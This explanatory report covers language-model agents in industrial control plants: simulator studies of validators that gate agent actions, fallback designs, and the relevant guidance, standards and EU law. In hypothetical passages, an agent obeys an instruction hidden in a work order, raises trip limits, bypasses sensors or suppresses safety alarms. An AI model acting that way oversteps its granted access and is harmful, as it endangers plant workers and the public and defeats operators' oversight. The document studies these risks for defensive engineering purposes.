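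Suppose the invented tank has a floor area of 50 square metres and holds 1.2 metres of water, and the pump draws in air if the level falls below 0.5 metres. The inflow is 100 cubic metres an hour and the pump removes 150. An agent proposes running the pump for another 30 minutes. The simulation predicts that the level will fall by 0.5 metres to 0.7 metres, so the validator accepts. But if the tank has an undetected leak of 25 cubic metres an hour, the level falls to 0.45 metres and the pump draws in air. A validator that used an exact copy of the plant would have included the leak and rejected the proposal. Alhazmi's validator is more realistic because its simulation lacked the disturbance, and it approved actions that contributed to trips.

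OperAItor's simulated clock also stopped while the agent was deciding. When the pump that returns liquid to the column failed and nobody intervened, the plant stopped 6.9 minutes later. The detector needed up to two minutes to confirm this fault, leaving about five minutes for a decision. Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B took between 5.6 and 6.8 minutes on average when the validator ran a simulation, so in a real plant they might have been too late. GPT-5 nano took 8 seconds without a validator, 28 with fixed checks and nearly two minutes with simulation. Alhazmi allowed three simulated minutes for each decision, regardless of how long the model took.

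In both studies, the automatic protection read the plant's true condition instead of a sensor, so a stuck gauge like Buncefield's couldn't disable it, although one can in a real plant. Alhazmi added no sensor or valve faults of his own, and neither study included an attacker who falsified readings. All 20 OperAItor scenarios contain real faults, so its results can't show how often an agent would harm a healthy plant after a false alert.

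### Checks that miss slow drift or block normal operation

A third simulator study shows that a validator can both accept bad actions and reject good ones. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash set purity targets for the top and bottom products of a distillation column every five minutes, and a conventional controller worked to meet them. For comparison, the same kind of controller also ran without an agent.

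When the column started far from its target, the agent's error was about a third of the conventional controller's. After a disturbance, which is closer to what an alert reports, the agent's error was about ten times the controller's. The agent's advantage on the first task may not hold for other models, since only 33 of 800 attempts at that task finished with a second model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super.

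Some of the agent's worst results came when purity drifted after a feed increase and the agent adopted the drifting values as its new targets. It did this in six of ten runs at one operating point. Rosenthal's validator, which simulated 30 minutes ahead and checked nine limits, passed the early steps because each was harmless within that time. Once the column neared a limit, the validator began to block proposals and hold the last accepted target. This cut the error in the worst runs from 11.5 to 0.77, but the column stayed off its proper target. The validator once blocked the agent's attempt to return because the change was too abrupt. Adding one line to the prompt kept the agent from adopting the drifting values in all ten runs.

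The validator also blocked normal operation. The column's target purity and one of the safety limits were both 99%, so the smallest overshoot counted as a violation. At one operating point, the validator rejected the plant's normal target at the first step of all 50 runs, and each run ended there. Across the test, it blocked 590 proposals. In 318 cases it replaced a wrong target with the proper one, in 221 it replaced the proper target with itself, and in 51 it ended the run because there was no earlier target to fall back on.

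An earlier system had a different fallback. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) had language models choose how to recover a simulated four-tank mixing plant. Fixed checks and a simulation tested each plan, and a separate safety system was to take over if none passed within a time limit. GPT-4.1 mini succeeded in all 60 runs and GPT-4o mini in 51. The totals appear to include ten runs without a fault, which would mean GPT-4o mini succeeded in 41 of the 50 runs with a fault.

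GPT-4o mini never left out a necessary valve or pump. It failed by adding others, such as switching on a worn pump that the plan excluded, or by choosing a bypass when the normal route still worked. A validator that checks only whether the necessary equipment is running would miss these errors, so it also has to reject commands that aren't part of the plan.

### What should happen after a rejection?

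The studies use four fallbacks: take no new action, use the least bad proposal, hold the last accepted target, or hand over to a safety system. None is safe in every case. If a validator rejects every proposal while the tank is filling, taking no new action lets it keep filling. Holding the last accepted target is little better if that target was already wrong. Choosing the least bad proposal works only if the simulation is accurate.

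The tank in the earlier example was 15 minutes from overflowing. Engineers could set a deadline for the agent before testing it. If the agent has no accepted plan after five minutes, the software should call the operator, who then has ten minutes left. If she doesn't respond, a high-level switch that uses neither the agent nor its level sensor should close the valve.

A rejection is also more useful if it includes the reason. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) recommend naming the limit that was violated, the size of the violation and the equipment involved. They also suggest restricting how often the agent may repeat the same kind of error. Fixed checks take almost no time, so the agent can make many attempts, but each simulation takes time that the operator may need.

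### Should a language model have this authority?

According to the tutorial, a language model should never have authority to carry out an action, because models can invent component names, propose impossible actions and ignore equipment limits. CISA and its partners likewise advise against using language models for safety decisions. Alhazmi says his results contradict the view that they are too unpredictable for such work.

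The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, because the software in the tutorial's design carries out an action once the validator accepts it, without human approval. Alhazmi's agent worked in much the same way. The tutorial therefore moves the decision from the language model to the validator, which helps only if the validator catches the dangerous actions. The validator failed to catch them in Alhazmi's three trips and Rosenthal's slow drift.

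Misra and colleagues offer a more useful way to divide authority. At their lowest level, the agent may explain, recommend checks and suggest calling someone, but not issue commands. At the next, it may propose limited corrections for a human to approve. At the highest, it may act within a fixed menu and fixed limits. The agent's authority can shrink during an incident, for example when a sensor becomes unreliable, but a justification generated by the model can't expand it. In one of their test cases, the right answer is to call for help, even though the agent could name a direct remedy. They also state that a good result in their tests does not authorize using an agent in a plant.

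The case for the highest level is weak on present evidence. In Alhazmi's test, a good model with a short menu kept one simulated plant running through known kinds of trouble, but the engineered controller and the rule table did equally well. The tutorial itself advises against an agent when existing rules already cover the problem, when there are few possible faults, or when the plant must react in milliseconds. An agent might be worth its risks in situations that no rule covers, but Alhazmi says the prepared functions and procedures could handle every situation in his test.

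A plant could still let an agent log alerts, notify people and propose changes to setpoints. Starting a standby pump would be a sensible first action to automate because it costs little and is easy to reverse, though a fixed rule may do it just as well. A shutdown needs far stronger evidence than an ordinary alert provides, so that decision should stay with the operator and the independent safety system.

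Before giving an agent any control, engineers could connect it to live data without letting it send commands, and compare its proposals with what the operators did. This would show how often it proposes intervening after false alerts, which the simulator studies barely measured. The tutorial also recommends using a fixed version of the language model and replaying recorded faults after every update.

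## What do official guidance, safety standards and law require?

Government guidance is only advice. A plant must follow an industry standard when a contract, permit or regulator requires it, and a law binds everyone it covers. The main guidance, standards and laws allow language-model agents in plants, but an agent that changes setpoints must meet far more conditions than one that only explains alerts.

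### The joint guidance of December 2025

The most specific official advice is guidance that CISA published on 3 December 2025 with Australia's ASD, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. It covers machine-learning detectors, language models and agents. According to its disclaimer, the guidance is voluntary and does not override existing law.

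The agencies want operators to consider first whether an established tool would be enough. NSA (2025) advises in its summary that operators add AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. An agent would not have met that condition in the simulated chemical plant, because a simple table of rules did as well in the dangerous episodes.

The guidance includes a fictional assessment of software that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The assessment sets targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% gain in overall equipment effectiveness, but it gives no figure for false alarms, which only have to be "rare". Elsewhere, the agencies tell operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives. At the example plant, the comparison is 14.4 false alerts a day against 0.13 true ones. The guidance sets no acceptable ratio, so the plant has to work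 one out from its own costs.

The agencies' warning against letting language models make safety decisions refers to physical safety. Choosing whether to keep filling a petrol tank that may be full is clearly a safety decision, but choosing which filter to clean first usually isn't. Many setpoints are harder to classify, such as a water tank's target level, which affects both the electricity bill and the risk of an overflow.

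The guidance advises limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice them, but it doesn't rule out AI control. Where AI does update control logic, engineers should build in points where a person must intervene, triggered by a safety threshold, another sensor or a change of state. For example, an agent might adjust the tank's target level within a narrow band but have to call the operator if a second gauge disagreed with the first.

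The agencies prefer that operators push readings out of the plant network, through one-way transfers where possible, so that the AI system has no standing connection into it. They also warn against giving sensitive data to models hosted by outside companies. Network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety documents are especially valuable to attackers, but an agent needs documents like these to explain an alert well. A plant may therefore have to run the model on its own server or accept vaguer explanations.

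The agencies also recommend that operators test the system away from live equipment, record its inputs and outputs under its own identity, and return the plant to conventional automation or manual control if performance falls below set limits. They say contracts should require vendors to disclose any AI in their products and let the operator switch it off. They acknowledge that current AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that AI may not meet the safety standards of critical infrastructure. Engineers therefore still depend on older standards that don't deal specifically with language models.

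### IEC 61511 and the safety system

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, such as chemicals, oil and gas. Engineers list what could go wrong and how often, then decide how much of the risk each layer of protection must remove. For each automatic safety function, they specify what triggers it, what the safe state is and how quickly the plant must reach it. They test the function before startup, retest it at set intervals and assess any change before making it.

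Each safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL). In the usual case, where the plant rarely needs the function, it must fail less than one time in 10 when called on for SIL 1, less than one time in 100 for SIL 2, and less than one time in 1,000 for SIL 3. By the rule of three, to support a SIL 2 claim for an agent, an engineer would need to see the same unchanged model handle about 300 independent demands without a failure.

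Test results alone would not be enough to meet IEC 61511, because the standard also governs how engineers specify, write and check safety software. Nobody can check a language model's internal reasoning line by line. IEC 61508, the broader standard on which IEC 61511 is based, lists artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above.

An agent with no safety role can still weaken a safety instrumented system (SIS) that it can change. The SIS has to work when ordinary control has failed, and an agent that moves setpoints is part of ordinary control. If the agent could also raise a trip limit or bypass a sensor, one wrong diagnosis might lead it to overfill a tank and disable the switch that should have stopped the flow. The agent should therefore have no means of sending commands to the SIS, although it can receive a copy of the SIS's readings. An independent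 safeguard can still fail, as it did at Buncefield, where the tank's separate high-level switch was inoperable.

Even a fully independent SIS offers less protection if the agent makes the plant rely on it more often. When demands are rare,

accidents per year ≈ demands per year × chance that the SIS fails on demand

Suppose a tank under ordinary control reaches its hard limit once in ten years, and the safety instrumented system (SIS) that should then act fails once in 200 demands. Accidents then occur at a rate of 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year, or one in 2,000 years. If the agent's mistakes add one demand every two years, the rate rises to 0.6 × 0.005 = 0.003 a year, or one in about 330 years. Accidents become six times as frequent even though the SIS is as reliable as before. Engineers therefore have to include the agent's errors in the risk assessment before giving it control.

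An agent that never controls equipment can still affect a plant's safety assessment. Many plants count the operator's response to an alarm as a layer of protection, typically assuming that the operator fails no more than one time in ten. If the agent hides or downgrades such an alarm, that assumption may no longer hold. An agent can sort a detector's alerts, but it should leave these alarms alone.

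### IEC 62443 and network access

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for securing industrial control systems. Engineers divide the plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs and control the connections between zones, which are called conduits. Safety equipment goes in a separate zone. Each zone has a target security level, from 1 for protection against casual or accidental misuse to 4 for protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources.

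The access rules cover software as well as people, so an agent needs its own account with only the rights its task requires. An agent that explains alerts needs read access to a copy of the historian and some documents. One that changes setpoints also needs a conduit into the control zone. A gateway on that conduit could pass a target level between 2 and 3 metres for one named tank and reject everything else, including any message to the SIS. If the agent used the operator's login instead, it would have all the operator's rights, and the logs wouldn't show whether the operator or the agent had acted.

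Access control checks who sent a command, not whether the command makes sense. If an attacker hides an instruction in a work order and the agent obeys it, the command will arrive from the right account over the right conduit. The gateway then limits the damage. A wrong target of 3 metres may be a nuisance, whereas an agent with an engineer's rights could rewrite the PLC's program. A security assessment of the agent should therefore also cover who can write to the maintenance system.

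### Rules for grids and pipelines

Some binding sector rules already cover work that an agent might do. NERC sets mandatory reliability standards for the North American bulk power system. Its standard CIP-015-1, which the US federal energy regulator approved in 2025, requires utilities to detect and evaluate anomalous traffic inside the protected networks of their more important control systems. Utilities can choose their own methods, so an agent could help with the evaluation, but the utility remains responsible for complying.

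US regulations require pipeline companies to identify, at least once a month, safety-related points in their SCADA systems that have generated false alarms, or whose alarms have been inhibited for longer than the work on them required. An agent that suppressed a safety-related alarm could easily add to the points a company has to identify. NIST's OT security guide, by contrast, is advice for private operators.

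### When is software high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on providers and users of "high-risk" systems. Annex III, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, lists the uses that can be high-risk, including AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of water, gas, heating or electricity supply.

The European Union changed its definition of a safety component in July 2026 through a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the recitals, which explain the law, the provider determines the intended purpose, and a system has no safety function if it is meant solely to assist users, improve performance or automate work.

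Recital 55 of the original Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly. These components directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but the infrastructure can run without them. One example is a system that monitors water pressure.

The recital excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, so a tool that only detects intruders in Modbus traffic would fall outside the category. The exclusion would not cover a detector that monitors tank levels for both attacks and worn pumps, because cybersecurity isn't its only purpose.

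The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are meant to make classification easier. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives these examples, among others:

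| Supply | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | A pressure sensor in a monitoring system; a tool that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water | |
| Gas | | A tool that predicts pipeline maintenance, with separate safety systems still working |
| Electricity | Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load, grid stability or shutdowns | Anomaly detection for an operator to check; warnings of possible outages; cybersecurity monitoring |

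The two examples of anomaly detection on electricity grids could describe the same product. The Commission says the second lacks a direct safety function because it only informs the operator's decision, but the first also supports human decisions. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement has no effect under the draft on whether a system is high-risk. A supplier would therefore be unwise to rely on the operator's review to keep its detector out of the high-risk category.

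According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft covers only operators that their government has designated as "critical entities" under a separate EU directive. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at a large utility but not at a small waterworks. Operators don't have to tell suppliers about their designation, and can instead require high-risk compliance in the purchase documents.

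### Human oversight and the start date

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it in a safe state. They must also remain aware of automation bias.

The procedure for stopping an agent has to restore a safe setpoint as well as switch the agent off. Otherwise, if the agent has just raised a tank's target level, the PLC will keep filling the tank to the new level after the agent stops.

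Knowing about automation bias also gives reviewers little protection against it. In the experiment with physicians trained in AI, wrong advice still lowered their diagnostic scores. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, but that share, measured with test alerts, would be better evidence of effective oversight than a training certificate.

These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure systems in Annex III, instead of 2 August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new date is fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. But McCann FitzGerald says public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, which may affect some publicly owned waterworks. Replacing the language model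 inside an agent might count as a significant change, so a plant that expects to update its model can't count on the exemption.

### An agent that only explains alerts

A waterworks might have an agent that reads an exported copy of the historian and writes a probable cause beside each alert, but can't dismiss alerts or send commands. This design follows the joint guidance closely, provided the plant also logs the agent's answers and checks how often they are right. Under IEC 62443, the agent needs only read access. Under IEC 61511, it can stay outside the safety system, although engineers should consider whether a wrong explanation could delay the operator's response to a safety alarm.

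The agent is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act if its provider intends it only to assist the operator. This conclusion is weaker if the operator uses the agent's advice to decide on shutdowns, or if a wrong explanation could endanger people. Even if the agent is not high-risk, the amended Act requires the plant to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI.

If the plant later lets the agent dismiss alerts, engineers should treat this as a new use and repeat the risk assessment and the legal classification, even if the software is almost the same.

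### An agent that changes setpoints

If the agent can change the tank's target level, the joint guidance would have the plant limit what the agent can do without a person, add points where a person can intervene, and keep a way to return to ordinary control. IEC 62443 then calls for a separate account for the agent and a tightly restricted communication path (conduit). IEC 61511 requires engineers to consider the agent's mistakes as possible causes of an accident and to prevent it from accessing the safety instrumented system (SIS).

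The EU classification depends on the setpoint's purpose and on what a malfunction could do. If the agent is meant to keep chlorine at a safe concentration, its purpose is to protect health, and a designated operator should expect it to be classified as high-risk. An agent that fills the tank at night to save money on electricity could still qualify as a safety component if a malfunction could flood a building or leave a hospital without water.

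In the Commission's traffic examples, software that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while software that only analyses traffic flow, without directly triggering changes, is not. An agent that writes setpoints is closer to the software that adjusts lights, which is a reason for caution.

Requiring the operator to approve every change would follow the joint guidance and could form part of the oversight that Article 14 requires. Even then, on Addleshaw Goddard's reading, the agent would still be in the high-risk category.
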